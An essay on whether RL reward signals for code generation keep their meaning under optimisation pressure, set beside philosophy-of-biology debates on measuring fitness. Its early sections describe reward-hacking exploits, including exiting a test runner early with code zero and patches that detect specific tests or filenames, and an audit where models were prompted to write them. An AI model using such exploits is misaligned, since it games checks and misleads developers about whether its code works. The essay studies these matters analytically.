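# Whether a training objective can keep a stable operational meaning under optimisation pressure

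## Reward signals, measures and three senses of meaning

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by giving numerical rewards for what it does and adjusting it to do more of what received high rewards. Developers use it, for example, to train language models to write computer programs. The model writes a program from a description of a task, and the program receives a reward of 1 if it passes every test in a set and 0 otherwise. The developers want a program that does what the description asks for, and they take a 1 as a sign that they have one. Training then makes 1s more frequent. Whether a 1 still means the same thing after training is an open question, and the answer depends on how we define "mean".

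### Training by reward

The scoring procedure turns behaviour into a number, and that number is the reward signal. For code, *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) gives the procedure as a formula. A test suite is a list of inputs $I_j$, each with the output $O_j$ that a correct program should produce. The reward for a program $C$ is

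$$R(C)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Exec}(C,I_j)=O_j \text{ for every } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\mathrm{Exec}(C,I_j)$ is the output of $C$ when it runs on $I_j$.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short teaching program for the same job. It saves the candidate program and the tests in a temporary folder, starts a standard test runner, and waits at most three seconds. If the runner finishes with exit code zero, the usual signal of success, the reward is 1; otherwise it is 0. A system is trained on the reward that the running code computes, even where that differs from the formula its designers had in mind. Here, a correct program that needs four seconds earns 1 by the formula but 0 by the code, and a program that shuts the test runner down early with exit code zero earns 1 by the code although no test has finished. The listing includes a warning that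 real use needs a hardened sandbox.

The policy is the learned rule by which the system chooses what to do. For a language model, the policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to each program $y$ that the model might write for a task $x$. In a typical update, the model writes several programs for one task, the procedure scores each of them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that programs with above-average scores become more probable and the rest less so. The process then repeats with other tasks. The training objective, which these updates are meant to increase, is the average reward over tasks and over the programs the policy writes for them.

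The score is the only information the update has about what the developers wanted. *TritonRL* (2025), on training models to write code for graphics processors, claims that the reward signal alone shapes the model's behaviour. This slightly overstates its role. The starting policy matters too, because reward can only make a program more likely if the policy already writes it occasionally.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly the process selects for behaviour that scores high. One simple way to put a number on it comes from El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, who imagine a large pool of candidates from which a selector keeps only the top share $\alpha$ by score. A smaller $\alpha$ means more pressure. In training there is no fixed pool, because the policy itself moves, and the usual yardstick is how far it has moved from its starting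 point $\pi_0$:

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The two measures agree where both apply. A policy that reproduces exactly the top share $\alpha$ of the starting policy's outputs is at a distance of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ from the starting policy, which is about 4.6 for the top 1%.

### Measures and what they measure

An operational measure is a stated procedure that yields a value for some property. On the ordinary view, the procedure and the property are distinct, though operationalism, a thesis about meaning, identifies them. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a medical case in which the procedure measured something other than the intended property. Researchers used a model to find the best predictors of stroke in health records. Among the strongest were accidental injuries,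 benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records counted people as stroke patients only if they had gone to a doctor, received the right tests and been given the billing code for stroke, and the model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care.

In training by reward, the property at issue is the intended quality, meaning what the designers want the reward signal to track, such as correct code or a true answer. The test suite is an operational measure of it. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team builds such measures in bulk for its own coding models. They take a change that programmers once made to a public software project, separate the fix from its tests, and restore the project to its broken state. The tests must fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. This check shows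 that the tests can distinguish one known success from one known failure, but not how they treat the many other programs a model might write. The team found some tests that checked behaviour unrelated to the task and others that required a spelling mistake in the output because the original fix contained one, so a wrong program may pass and a correct one may fail.

The intended quality can itself be vague. *The Verification Horizon* argues that people often cannot fully state what they want until a counterexample shows them what they left out. Treating the quality as binary, $Q=1$ or $Q=0$, is enough for most of what follows, but it is an idealisation. If the designers have not decided whether a certain program would count as correct, $Q$ has no value yet for that program.

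A strategy here is a way of getting a high score. An exploit is a strategy that raises the score without the intended quality, and a system under training or evaluation is reward hacking when it uses exploits. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) collected exploits by asking a language model to produce them. One patch applied the required database settings only when the file names exactly matched those in the test. Another checked which function had called it and behaved differently if the caller was one of two particular tests. Rajan counts a patch as an exploit if it passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference fix, which the project's programmers wrote. Matching the reference is a workable stand-in for the intended quality, but again only a measure of it. In 15 cases from a later part of his audit, a model's patch followed the task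 description more closely than the reference did.

### Three senses in which a reward has a meaning

In the computed sense, the meaning of a reward is the function that its scoring procedure computes. For the teaching program above, a reward of 1 means that the test runner finished with exit code zero within three seconds. Anyone can work this out from the code and the tests. This meaning stays the same however much the policy changes, as long as the code, the tests and the system that runs them do not change.

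In the indicated sense, the meaning is what a high score shows about the intended quality, given the current policy. For a pass-or-fail reward it is a conditional probability,

$$P(Q=1 \mid R=1,\ \pi),$$

the chance that a program is correct, given that it passed and that this policy wrote it. The $\pi$ in the condition is easy to overlook, and it is what allows the indicated sense to move while the computed sense stands still.

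Training can make a pass weaker evidence of a correct program even if the tests stay the same and the system writes correct programs more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training uses two tasks equally often. On the easy task, the starting policy writes a correct program half the time and never an exploit. On the hard task, it writes a correct program once in a thousand attempts and an exploit ten times in a thousand. Nearly all passes at the start come from the easy task, and 98 per cent of all passes are correct programs. Now suppose that training multiplies the chance of every passing program for a task by the same factor, until every output passes. All passes on the easy task are still correct. On the hard task there are still ten exploits for every correct program, so one pass in eleven is correct. Each task now supplies half the passes, so only about 55 per cent of all passes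 are correct. Correct programs have risen from 25 to 55 per cent of everything the system writes, but a pass is weaker evidence because training made passes common on a task where most passes are exploits.

Real figures from Rajan's audit point the same way. He took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bug reports from open-source software with tests attached, and asked a model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. With Claude Sonnet 4, 11 of the 49 test suites (22.4 per cent) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure on the same tests averaged 57.8 per cent over three runs. He concludes that such a rate reflects both the tests and the attacker. The rate is not the conditional probability above, because both models were told to cheat and could see part of the reference fix,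 and because a difference in behaviour is not always an error. If one counts only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions, the two rates are 8.2 and 21.8 per cent.

Another part of the audit gives a more direct estimate of the probability that a passing patch is correct. Developers had trained an open coding agent on records of solved tasks, keeping only those whose patches passed the tests. Rajan examined 873 of these patches, none of them a copy of the reference fix, and a language model reviewer classified 6.9 per cent as wrong. Combining this review with a second gives a figure between 6.4 and 10.5 per cent, depending on the method. No person checked the labels, and the probes that exposed the errors tried only a handful of inputs per patch, so some errors may have been missed. Still, for the policy that wrote these patches, a pass on these tasks seems to have indicated a correct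 fix around nine times in ten, though that rate would not carry over to another policy.

In the learned sense, the meaning of a reward is what the trained system comes to pursue because of it. Suppose two systems are trained on tasks with tests so thorough that only correct programs pass, and both end up with perfect scores. One has come to write what the description asks for, and the other whatever the tests will accept. They can't be told apart during training, because the same function scores both and a pass guarantees a correct program in either case. On a task with careless tests, they behave differently. So the learned sense can differ between systems while the computed and indicated senses are the same for both. The learned sense can also stay the same while the indicated sense changes, since the second system pursues the same thing on careless tests as on thorough ones, even though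 a pass no longer guarantees a correct program.

The learned sense is the hardest of the three to establish, because it concerns what a system would do in situations where nobody has scored it. Rajan cites findings that reward hacking learned in realistic coding tasks spreads to other kinds of misbehaviour, which inspecting the tests alone could not have revealed. When developers repair a scoring procedure to stop an exploit, they deliberately change the computed sense, hoping to restore the indicated one. What the system has already learned to pursue may or may not change as a result.

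### Two wordings of Goodhart's law

People who worry about rewards losing their meaning usually invoke Goodhart's law, which has two common wordings that differ more than they seem to. The first comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, who said at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". *Goodhart’s law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry by Goodhart reposted on a blog about central banking, gives the background. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, and they targeted whichever measure of the money supply had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure the bank had chosen. Goodhart calls his remark a "humorous, throwaway line"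 based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the regularities were real but depended on the institutions in place when economists collected the data. McIntyre (2000) quotes a reference book's explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets. Statisticians could still add up the money supply as they always had, but once the banks' customers and competitors changed their strategies, a given figure no longer indicated what it had before. The law in this form therefore concerns the indicated sense.

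The second wording is better known. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was condensing a nearly identical statement in Hoskin's *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996). Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes students less well as everyone comes to expect one. This too is about the indicated sense, since the result comes to show less about the student. But Strathern's sentence omits Goodhart's "tend to", and it makes becoming a target sufficient for the decline.

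Taken literally, that is too strong for machine learning. Thomas and Uminsky point out that in deep learning a measure is the target by definition, so every training objective would be a bad measure from the first update. The 873 patches are evidence against this, because they were selected for passing the tests and most were still sound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show mathematically that the outcome depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. In some cases the correlation between measure and goal among top scorers weakens extremely slowly, and in others it reverses.

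Neither wording is about the learned sense. A bank can invent a new kind of deposit without coming to care about the money supply. Nor does either wording imply that the meaning of a measure is indeterminate, in the sense that no fact settles which of several candidates is right. In the calculation above, the indicated sense fell from 98 per cent to 55 per cent, and both values are definite. This shows that the meaning changed, but it would take a further argument to show that there is no fact about what the meaning is.

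### Why evolution offers a comparison

Biology may offer such an argument. Natural selection, like training, works by results. The heritable traits of organisms that leave more descendants become more common, whatever the means by which those organisms succeeded. What succeeds also depends on what competitors do. A thick shell protects a snail less once crabs with stronger claws become common. Some philosophers of biology have concluded from such arms races that fitness, the capacity to survive and leave descendants in an environment, has no single measure. Training follows a similar pattern, in which a policy finds a new way to pass the tests, developers change them, and the policy finds another. Engineers have already borrowed the vocabulary, and *The Verification Horizon* describes policy and scoring procedure as in "co-evolution". The parallel is incomplete because developers want something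 from the programs beyond the score, whereas natural selection has no designer and so nothing that clearly corresponds to an intended quality.

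## The arms-race argument about measuring fitness

### The tautology problem and the propensity interpretation

The claim that fitness has no single measure grew out of an older dispute about whether the theory of natural selection explains anything. Herbert Spencer summed up the theory in 1864 as the survival of the fittest. Using this as an explanation requires a way to tell which organisms are the fittest, and biologists have often counted offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* cites the biologist C. H. Waddington, who in 1968 described the fittest individuals as those best at leaving gametes (eggs and sperm) to the next generation. With that definition, "fitter organisms leave more offspring" means "organisms that leave more offspring leave more offspring". No observation could contradict this, and it can't explain why one type spread while another died out. Opponents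 of Darwin's theory have long pressed this objection, known as the tautology problem.

Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, answered it with the propensity interpretation of fitness. They treated fitness as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and if it breaks when dropped, its fragility helps to explain why. On this view, fitness is an organism's probabilistic tendency to leave offspring in a given environment, and the number it actually leaves is an effect of that tendency. Two plants with the same genes in the same soil are equally fit even if a falling branch crushes one of them before it sets seed. The slogan then means that fitter organisms will probably leave more offspring. This leaves room for drift, which is change in a population due to chance rather than differences in fitness.

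To compare organisms, biologists need to turn the tendency into a number. The obvious choice is the expected number of offspring:

$$A(O,E)=\sum_i P(Q_i^{OE})\,Q_i^{OE}$$

Here $O$ is an organism, $E$ is its environment, and $A$ is its "adaptedness", Brandon's word for expected fitness. $Q_i^{OE}$ is the $i$th possible number of offspring that $O$ might have in $E$, and $P(Q_i^{OE})$ is the probability that it has that many. The sum multiplies each possible number by its probability and adds the results. Sober (2001), in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, describes an organism that has a probability of 0.5 of having no offspring, 0.25 of having one, and 0.125 each of having two or three. Its expected number of offspring is 0.875, which is roughly the average it would reach if it could live its life repeatedly in identical circumstances.

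In the encyclopedia's version of the propensity definition, $x$ is fitter than $y$ if $x$ has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring than $y$. The two versions can disagree. Suppose $x$ has three offspring with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4, while $y$ always has two. Then $x$ will probably leave more offspring than $y$, but its expected number is 1.8, compared with 2 for $y$. So there was more than one way to compare organisms by the same tendency even before anyone raised harder cases.

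### Equal averages and unequal numbers of descendants

Brandon's own example, from his book *Adaptation and Environment* (1990), shows why the expected number of offspring is not enough to measure fitness. Organism $a$ has two offspring every year. Organism $b$ has one in odd-numbered years and three in even-numbered years. Both average two. If parents die after reproducing and offspring inherit their parents' reproductive pattern, then over any two consecutive years $a$'s line multiplies by $2\times2=4$ and $b$'s line only by $1\times3=3$. After ten years, $a$ has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ descendants and $b$ has $3^5=243$.

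The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives figures of 512 and 243 for ten generations. These mix two ways of counting, though the conclusion is the same under either. If the founder counts as the first generation, the tenth arrives after nine rounds of reproduction. At that point $a$ has $2^9=512$ descendants, but $b$ has only 81, because the ninth year is one of its poor ones.

The average is misleading because populations grow by multiplication. The geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ numbers, accounts for this. It is 2 for $a$ and $\sqrt{1\times3}\approx1.73$ for $b$. Sober gives a more extreme example, in which a population of ten has an even chance each year of tripling or dying out. After three years, it has died out with probability 7/8 and has 270 members with probability 1/8, so its expected size is 33.75. The expected size grows by half every year, even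 though the population is almost certain to die out eventually.

John Gillespie, a population geneticist, worked out the general effect in a series of papers in the 1970s. Gillespie (1975), in *Natural Selection for within-Generation Variance in Offspring Number II. Discrete Haploid Models*, calls it a new form of natural selection, one that acts on the variance in offspring number. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) How much the variance matters depends on whether the members of a type have their good and bad luck together. Schreiber (2015) sets Gillespie's two results side by side. If the numbers vary only from one generation to the next, in a very large population, selection favours the type with the higher value of

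$$\mu_i-\frac{\tau_i^2}{2},$$

where $\mu_i$ is type $i$'s average number of offspring, which the formula assumes to be close to 1, and $\tau_i^2$ is the variance between generations. If they vary only among individuals of the same generation, in a population of size $N$, it favours the type with the higher value of

$$\mu_i-\frac{\sigma_i^2}{N},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance within a generation.

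Sober retells Gillespie's example of a bird whose nests each have about one chance in ten of escaping predators. If the bird lays ten eggs in one nest, it has ten offspring with probability 0.1 and none otherwise. If it lays five eggs in each of two nests, it has none with probability 0.81, five with probability 0.18 and ten with probability 0.01. The expected number is 1 either way, but the variance is 9 for one nest and 4.5 for two. In a population of 100, the second formula gives the one-nest type a fitness of 0.91 and the two-nest type 0.955. In a population of 10,000, the values are 0.9991 and 0.99955, so the two-nest type's advantage nearly disappears, because individual luck averages out among so many birds. Population size matters here even if no animal affects another. Sober imagines four cows in the corners of a large pasture. Two always have two calves, and the other two each flip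 a coin to decide between one and three. The cows have no contact, but the coin-flipping type's expected success relative to the other type still depends on how many cows there are.

These corrections also have limits. The formula for variation between generations is an approximation that fails when the mean is too far from 1. Brandon's organism $b$ has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, so the formula gives 1.5, well below the true geometric mean of 1.73. Frank (2011) calls the idea that selection maximises the geometric mean folk wisdom, true in special cases, and thinks the slogan "misleads as often as it helps". The encyclopedia cites work by Ekbohm, Fagerström and Ågren showing that selection sometimes favours more variance when average fitness is low.

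Ten years later, Beatty and Susan Finsen (the Mills of the 1979 paper) criticised their own proposal and added skew to the list. A distribution is skewed when one of its tails is longer than the other. Skew can matter by itself, as an invented example shows. Two types have offspring numbers that vary from year to year. Type $c$ has five offspring in one year out of three and two in the others, and type $d$ has one in one year out of three and four in the others. Both have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2, so any formula that contains only the mean and the variance gives them the same fitness. But over three such years $c$'s line multiplies by $5\times2\times2=20$ and $d$'s by $1\times4\times4=16$.

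Another difficulty is deciding how many generations to count. A mother with ten daughters has as many offspring as a mother with five daughters and five sons. In R. A. Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio, the difference between their strategies shows up only in the number of grandchildren. Sober argues that if what an organism does can affect the prospects of still later generations, there is no limit in principle to how many generations a measure of fitness may have to include.

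### From a correction term to an arms race

Brandon's response in 1990 was to subtract a correction from the expected number:

$$A^*(O,E)=\sum_i P(Q_i^{OE})\,Q_i^{OE}-f(E,\sigma^2)$$

The new term $f(E,\sigma^2)$ is a function of the variance $\sigma^2$ and the pattern of variation in the environment $E$. Brandon calls it a dummy function because we can specify its form only once we know the details of the case. For the birds with one or two nests, it is $\sigma^2/N$. For organism $b$, it must be about 0.27, the difference between the average of 2 and the geometric mean of 1.73. If skew also matters, $f$ needs another argument for it. Brandon's expression is therefore a schema for building formulas, and we can't use it to calculate fitness until we specify $f$.

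One might hope that biologists will eventually find the complete $f$. Frédéric Bouchard and Alex Rosenberg argued in "Fitness, Probability and the Principles of Natural Selection" (2004) that they won't, because of the way organisms compete. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry repeats the argument, which has five steps:

1. Every strategy for leaving more descendants provokes a counterstrategy among competing organisms, which may undercut it.
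2. Each strategy or counterstrategy can make a further statistical feature of reproduction relevant to fitness, and so add a term to $f$.
3. The number of available strategies and counterstrategies is indefinitely large.
4. So nobody can write $f$ out in full. Particular functions $f_1, f_2, f_3,\ldots$ turn the schema into an open-ended set of formulas, each suited to some organisms in some environments.
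5. Each formula in the set is an operational measure of fitness, and none of them is a definition of it.

Bouchard and Rosenberg argue only against defining fitness by a formula for numbers of descendants. They don't claim that fitness means nothing, or that it means something different in every environment. In the encyclopedia's version, the formulas are measurements of one property, comparative fitness, and are useful only if that property exists. They also suggest there that biologists need ecological fitness, an organism's success at solving the problems its environment sets, to tell selection from drift.

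Failure there would still be serious for the theory. According to the principle of natural selection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, if $x$ is fitter than $y$, then $x$ will probably have more descendants than $y$. If "fitter" stands for a schema with a blank in it, the principle is a schema too, and a schema is neither true nor false. If we fill the blank by seeing which type takes over, the tautology problem returns. Brandon accepts part of this. He holds that the theory prescribes a programme of research, and that a different, narrower principle applies in each case of selection. The entry argues that something must unify these narrower principles, and suggests that it is fitness itself.

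The argument is weakest where the encyclopedia equates the number of places in $f$ with the number of strategies and counterstrategies available in an environment. The nesting birds show that this is too strong. If predators respond to divided nests by searching for a second nest whenever they find the first, the bird's two nests survive or fail together, and the variance goes back up from 4.5 to 9. This counterstrategy removes the advantage of dividing the eggs, but the formula $\mu-\sigma^2/N$ still measures the result correctly, with only its inputs changed. If predators instead become common across the whole region in some years and rare in others, all the birds have their poor seasons at the same time. The variation is then between generations, and the form of the correction has to change as well, with 2 in place of $N$ as long as the fluctuations are mild.

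Some counterstrategies require a new formula for fitness, while others only require new inputs to the existing one. A short list of formulas could therefore be enough even if new strategies never stopped appearing. The list may still be endless, because a distribution has features beyond its mean, variance and skew, and each of them might matter in some case. But that would be due mostly to the mathematics of distributions, not to arms races.

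One can also keep the propensity interpretation without a universal formula. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defends the view that fitness is the ability, based on heritable physical traits, to survive and reproduce in a particular environment and population over a specified number of generations. She thus identifies what kind of property fitness is but leaves the time span to be specified. On such a view, the formulas of Brandon and Gillespie summarise this property in a single number, and they can fail even when the property itself is definite. Critics would ask what makes one organism's ability greater than another's when the summaries disagree. Pence and Ramsey try to answer that with a single long-run formula, and whether they succeed bears directly on the claim that the set of measures must stay open.

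### Rosenberg's argument against biological laws

Rosenberg had already used arms races for another purpose. His *Reductionism in a Historical Science* (2001) asks whether explanations in functional biology, which describes organs, cells and genes by what they do, are complete or need molecular biology to complete them. Part of his answer is that functional biology has no laws of its own to explain with. Selection does not distinguish between structures that have the same effects, so the members of a functional kind, such as wings, can be physically very different. He thinks it very unlikely that any biologically interesting generalisation holds for all of them without exception.

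Many philosophers would accept laws that have exceptions. A *ceteris paribus* law holds "other things being equal", and much of physics works this way. The law of gravitation by itself does not predict how a leaf falls, because air resistance interferes. Rosenberg allows such laws in physics because the number of interfering forces is small and finite, so physicists could in principle list them all. In biology, he says, arms races make the list endless. Every solution one lineage finds becomes a new problem for its competitors, so "conditions are never constant and ceteris is never paribus".

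Rosenberg's example is the generalisation that butterflies have eyespots, round markings on their wings. Eyespots draw birds away from the more vulnerable parts of the body, and they can look like the eyes of owls that prey on birds. In the long run, birds that can tell an eyespot from an owl's eye have an advantage. Once such birds are common, butterflies with eyespots die out or evolve another defence, perhaps a foul taste or the colours of a butterfly that already tastes foul. The birds then evolve a response. He concludes that if the space of possible moves is very large and there is enough time to try them, every regularity about functional kinds will eventually turn out false, or survive only because biologists have made it true by definition.

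Rosenberg extends the point to molecules. Biologists once held that all enzymes are proteins, that only nucleic acids carry hereditary information, and that information passes from DNA to RNA to protein. All three rules have exceptions. Some RNA catalyses its own splicing, prions are proteins that transmit their form, and retroviruses copy RNA into DNA. Rosenberg attributes these exceptions to natural selection's exploration of possible strategies, but they support his argument less well than the butterflies do. An arms race overturns a generalisation that was once true, whereas these exceptions, as far as anyone has shown, existed before biologists framed the rules, so the rules were false from the start.

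Rosenberg exempts the principles of natural selection from the arms-race argument, calling them the only real laws in biology. The 2004 argument casts doubt on that exemption. If arms races prevent us from completing the definition of "fitter", they also prevent us from stating those principles, unless fitness can be defined other than by reproduction. This may be why ecological fitness matters so much to Bouchard and Rosenberg.

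### Lange's reply

*The autonomy of functional biology*, Lange's 2004 reply to Rosenberg, begins with the condition about time. Every regularity would fail if evolution had enough time to try every move, but species die out, and eventually all life on Earth will, long before that could happen. So some generalisations of the form "the S is T" (the buckeye butterfly has eyespots, the human aorta carries blood away from the heart) will never be overtaken, and many more will last far longer than anyone in medicine or physiology needs them to.

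Rosenberg can answer that such a generalisation holds only by luck. If a certain mutation had occurred, birds would not have been fooled by the eyespots and the butterflies would have lost them. Lange takes this to be the real argument. It is now about possible arms races rather than actual ones, and it claims that biological generalisations might have failed, not that they will. It also needs the further premise that a law must hold under every supposition of that kind, and most of Lange's paper argues that functional biology need not accept this premise.

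Lange first shows that laws do not simply hold under more suppositions than accidents do. Suppose that all the wires on a table happen to be copper. Had copper been an insulator, the wires would still have been copper, but the law that copper conducts electricity would have failed. Philosophers usually deal with this by requiring laws to hold under every supposition that is consistent with the laws. The result depends on which laws are meant. If they are the laws of physics and the principles of natural selection, then a mutation that spoils the eyespots is consistent with them, and the eyespot generalisation is not a law. But choosing that list already assumes that functional biology has no laws, which is what Rosenberg set out to prove.

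Lange instead offers a test that favours no science in advance. A set of truths that includes everything its members logically imply is stable if all its members would still have been true under every supposition consistent with the set. The laws of physics pass this test, but a set that includes an accidental truth generally fails. Suppose a set includes the fact that the wires are copper but not the fact that the apples on a certain tree are ripe. The supposition that either some wire is not copper or some apple is not ripe is consistent with the set, because an unripe apple would satisfy it. But if that supposition had been true, the wires might not have been copper, since nothing guarantees that the apples would have been the ones to differ. The set of all truths passes trivially, because no false supposition is consistent with it.

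For sciences less exact than physics, Lange adjusts the test in two ways. First, the generalisations need only be reliable, meaning close enough to the truth for the field's purposes. Those purposes include explanation as well as prediction, so a reliable generalisation must also capture what John Stuart Mill called the "greater causes". A theory of tides can leave out the wind and the shape of the sea bed, but not the moon. A theory of burning based on phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, would not be reliable in this sense even if its predictions were good. Second, the generalisations need to remain reliable only under suppositions that are consistent with the set and of interest to the field.

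Lange works this through for island biogeography, the study of how many species live on isolated patches of habitat. One proposed law is

$$S=cA^z,$$

where $S$ is the number of species of some group on an island once arrivals and extinctions balance, $A$ is the island's area, and $c$ and $z$ are positive constants for that group of species and islands. With a $z$ of 0.3, for illustration, doubling the area raises the number of species by about 23 per cent. The law would fail if the Earth had never had a magnetic field, since cosmic rays might then have prevented life from arising. But biogeographers don't treat the Earth's magnetic field as a variable, so this is no objection to a law of theirs. It might also fail if many animals could navigate like airliners, because small islands would then be as easy to reach as large ones. That supposition contradicts other generalisations of the field,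 such as the one that distant islands have fewer species, and the test excludes it for that reason.

The area law would still hold in some hypothetical cases where the laws of physics would not. If birds had small anti-gravity organs that helped slightly at take-off, large islands would still receive more stray birds than small ones. Lange concludes that if the area law is a law, its necessity does not come from physics. He leaves open whether island biogeography has any laws, because there may be too many major influences for a few to stand out.

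The same reasoning applies to anatomy and medicine. A doctor may say that a man with a bullet through his aorta would have died even if he had reached hospital sooner. This claim relies on the fact that the aorta carries all the oxygenated blood to the body, which would still be true if the ambulance had been quicker. It might not be true if humans had evolved differently, but the doctor has no reason to consider that, because medicine does not treat our evolutionary history as a variable. So when Rosenberg points out that a mutation long ago would have overturned some generalisation about bodies, he describes a possibility outside the range that medicine considers.

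Eyespots are a harder case, because a functional biologist might well ask what would have happened if the buckeye butterfly had tasted foul to birds, and perhaps it would have had no eyespots. Lange replies that this supposition contradicts another reliable generalisation in the set, that the buckeye does not taste foul, so the test does not apply to it. He also separates two questions that Rosenberg treats as one. The first is why the butterfly has eyespots rather than being otherwise the same but without them, and the answer is that eyespots deter birds. The second is why it has eyespots rather than a foul taste. Lange agrees with Rosenberg that this is a question for evolutionary history and molecular biology.

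This last defence is less convincing than the rest of the reply. The more generalisations the set contains, the fewer suppositions are consistent with it, and Lange says that stability is trivial for the set of all truths. If the buckeye's taste is in the set, then presumably the eyesight of the local birds is too, and the test excludes many of the moves in an arms race because they contradict the set. The defence also undermines one of Lange's own examples. He says that the human windpipe would still have had rings of cartilage if cartilage had been blue, but if "cartilage is white" is in the set, the test never considers blue cartilage. The generalisations of anatomy owe their stability mainly to the limit on what anatomists want to know, which seems reasonable for anatomy.

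### Which premises survive

Some strategies never meet an effective counterstrategy because one of the lineages dies out first, so it is false that every strategy actually provokes one. The weaker claim that any strategy might meet one still holds, as does the claim that the number of strategies is indefinitely large, provided that it is about possible strategies. Lange writes about laws, not measures, so he does not discuss the claim that each strategy can add a term to $f$. The problem with that claim comes from cases like that of the nesting birds.

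The retreat from actual to possible arms races weakens Rosenberg's argument about laws more than his argument about fitness. A law of anatomy has to hold only in the cases anatomists care about, but a definition of fitness has to be right for every possible organism. One possible population in which skew matters is therefore enough to refute a definition that mentions only the mean and the variance. Lange's reply does not undermine the conclusion about definitions, whose truth depends on whether a single formula covers all possible cases.

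Measurement is different. A biologist who wants to compare two types in one lake over twenty generations needs a formula that is reliable for that lake and period. Biologists can be wrong about whether a formula is reliable for their case, however, as their treatment of Gillespie's second correction illustrates. Lehmann and Balloux (2007), in *Natural Selection on Fecundity Variance in Subdivided Populations*, think one likely reason most biologists ignored it is the general belief that natural populations are large, which would make $\sigma^2/N$ negligible. If that belief is true, leaving out the term is harmless. But natural populations also tend to consist of many small local groups, and Lehmann and Balloux point out that hardly anyone had studied what the variance does over the long run.

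Lange's other limit, on which suppositions are of interest, helps less with fitness than with the aorta. Medicine can ignore how birds or bacteria might have evolved over the past million years, but evolutionary biology can't, because arms races are part of its subject. Lange makes the same distinction when he says that, in a discussion of evolutionary history, it would be wrong to claim that blue cartilage would have left our windpipes unchanged. So a biologist studying a few generations can ignore new counterstrategies, because competitors have little time to evolve any. Over a period long enough for competitors to respond, the biologist has to check whether the old formula still fits.

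## Whether one quantity lies behind the many measures of fitness

Each formula for fitness that Brandon, Gillespie and their critics discussed works in some cases and fails in others, but all of them might approximate a single quantity. *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (Pence and Ramsey, 2013) proposes such a quantity. It first separates the thesis that fitness is a tendency to leave descendants from the mathematics that turns this tendency into a number. In the counterexamples about variance and skew, fitness differs but the number stays the same, so they count only against the mathematics. A better formula might avoid them without changing the thesis.

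Pence and Ramsey point to two difficulties that Brandon's correction for variance does not address. One is how many generations to count, the question Sober raised. Some fruit flies carry a mutation that leaves the number of their offspring unchanged but makes all of them sterile, and in other species similar mutations lead to sterility only dozens of generations later. The other difficulty is the timing of reproduction. Suppose each member of one line has two offspring at age five and then dies, while each member of another line does the same at age ten. Members of both lines have two offspring in a lifetime, but after ten years the early breeders' line has four members and the late breeders' line has two.

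### A growth rate over all possible lines of descent

Pence and Ramsey define the fitness of an individual organism as

$$F=\lim_{t\to\infty}e^{L(t)/t},\qquad\text{where}\quad L(t)=\int_{\Omega}\ln\phi(\omega,t)\,\Pr(\omega)\,d\omega$$

$\omega$ is one possible line of descent, a full history of which descendants the organism has and when they live. $\Omega$ is the set of all such histories, $\Pr(\omega)$ is the probability that $\omega$ happens, and $\phi(\omega,t)$ is the number of descendants alive at time $t$ in that history. The logarithm makes a doubling count equally whether a line grows from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The integral $L(t)$ averages these logarithms over all histories, weighted by their probabilities. Dividing by $t$ gives the growth per unit of time, and the limit extends the period indefinitely. The exponential then converts the result back into a factor by which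 the line multiplies.

The formula gives Brandon's two organisms their geometric means, 2 and about 1.73. The early and late breeders get $2^{1/5}\approx1.15$ and $2^{1/10}\approx1.07$ per year. A fly whose offspring are all sterile gets 0. The formula also handles skew without separate treatment, giving $\sqrt[3]{20}\approx2.71$ and $\sqrt[3]{16}\approx2.52$ to the two types that shared a mean of 3 and a variance of 2 but differed in skew.

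Simpler measures follow from the formula if we add assumptions. If nothing beyond the first generation makes a difference, we can drop the limit and look only one generation ahead. What remains is the geometric mean of the possible numbers of offspring. A standard series relates the geometric mean $G$ to the ordinary mean $\mu$:

$$\ln G=\ln\mu-\frac{M_2}{2\mu^2}+\frac{M_3}{3\mu^3}-\cdots$$

$M_2$ is the variance and $M_3$ is a measure of skew. If these and all later terms are small enough to ignore, $G$ equals $\mu$, Brandon's original expected number of offspring. Dividing the logarithm of that number by the length of a generation gives the Malthusian parameter, the growth rate of a population that grows exponentially.

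The series also helps explain Brandon's unfinished correction term. For variation over time, endlessly many features of a distribution might matter, as his critics said, but the logarithm alone determines how much each one counts. For the organism that alternates between one and three, the series gives about 1.76 using only the mean and the variance. This is much closer to the true value of 1.73 than the 1.5 from Gillespie's approximation.

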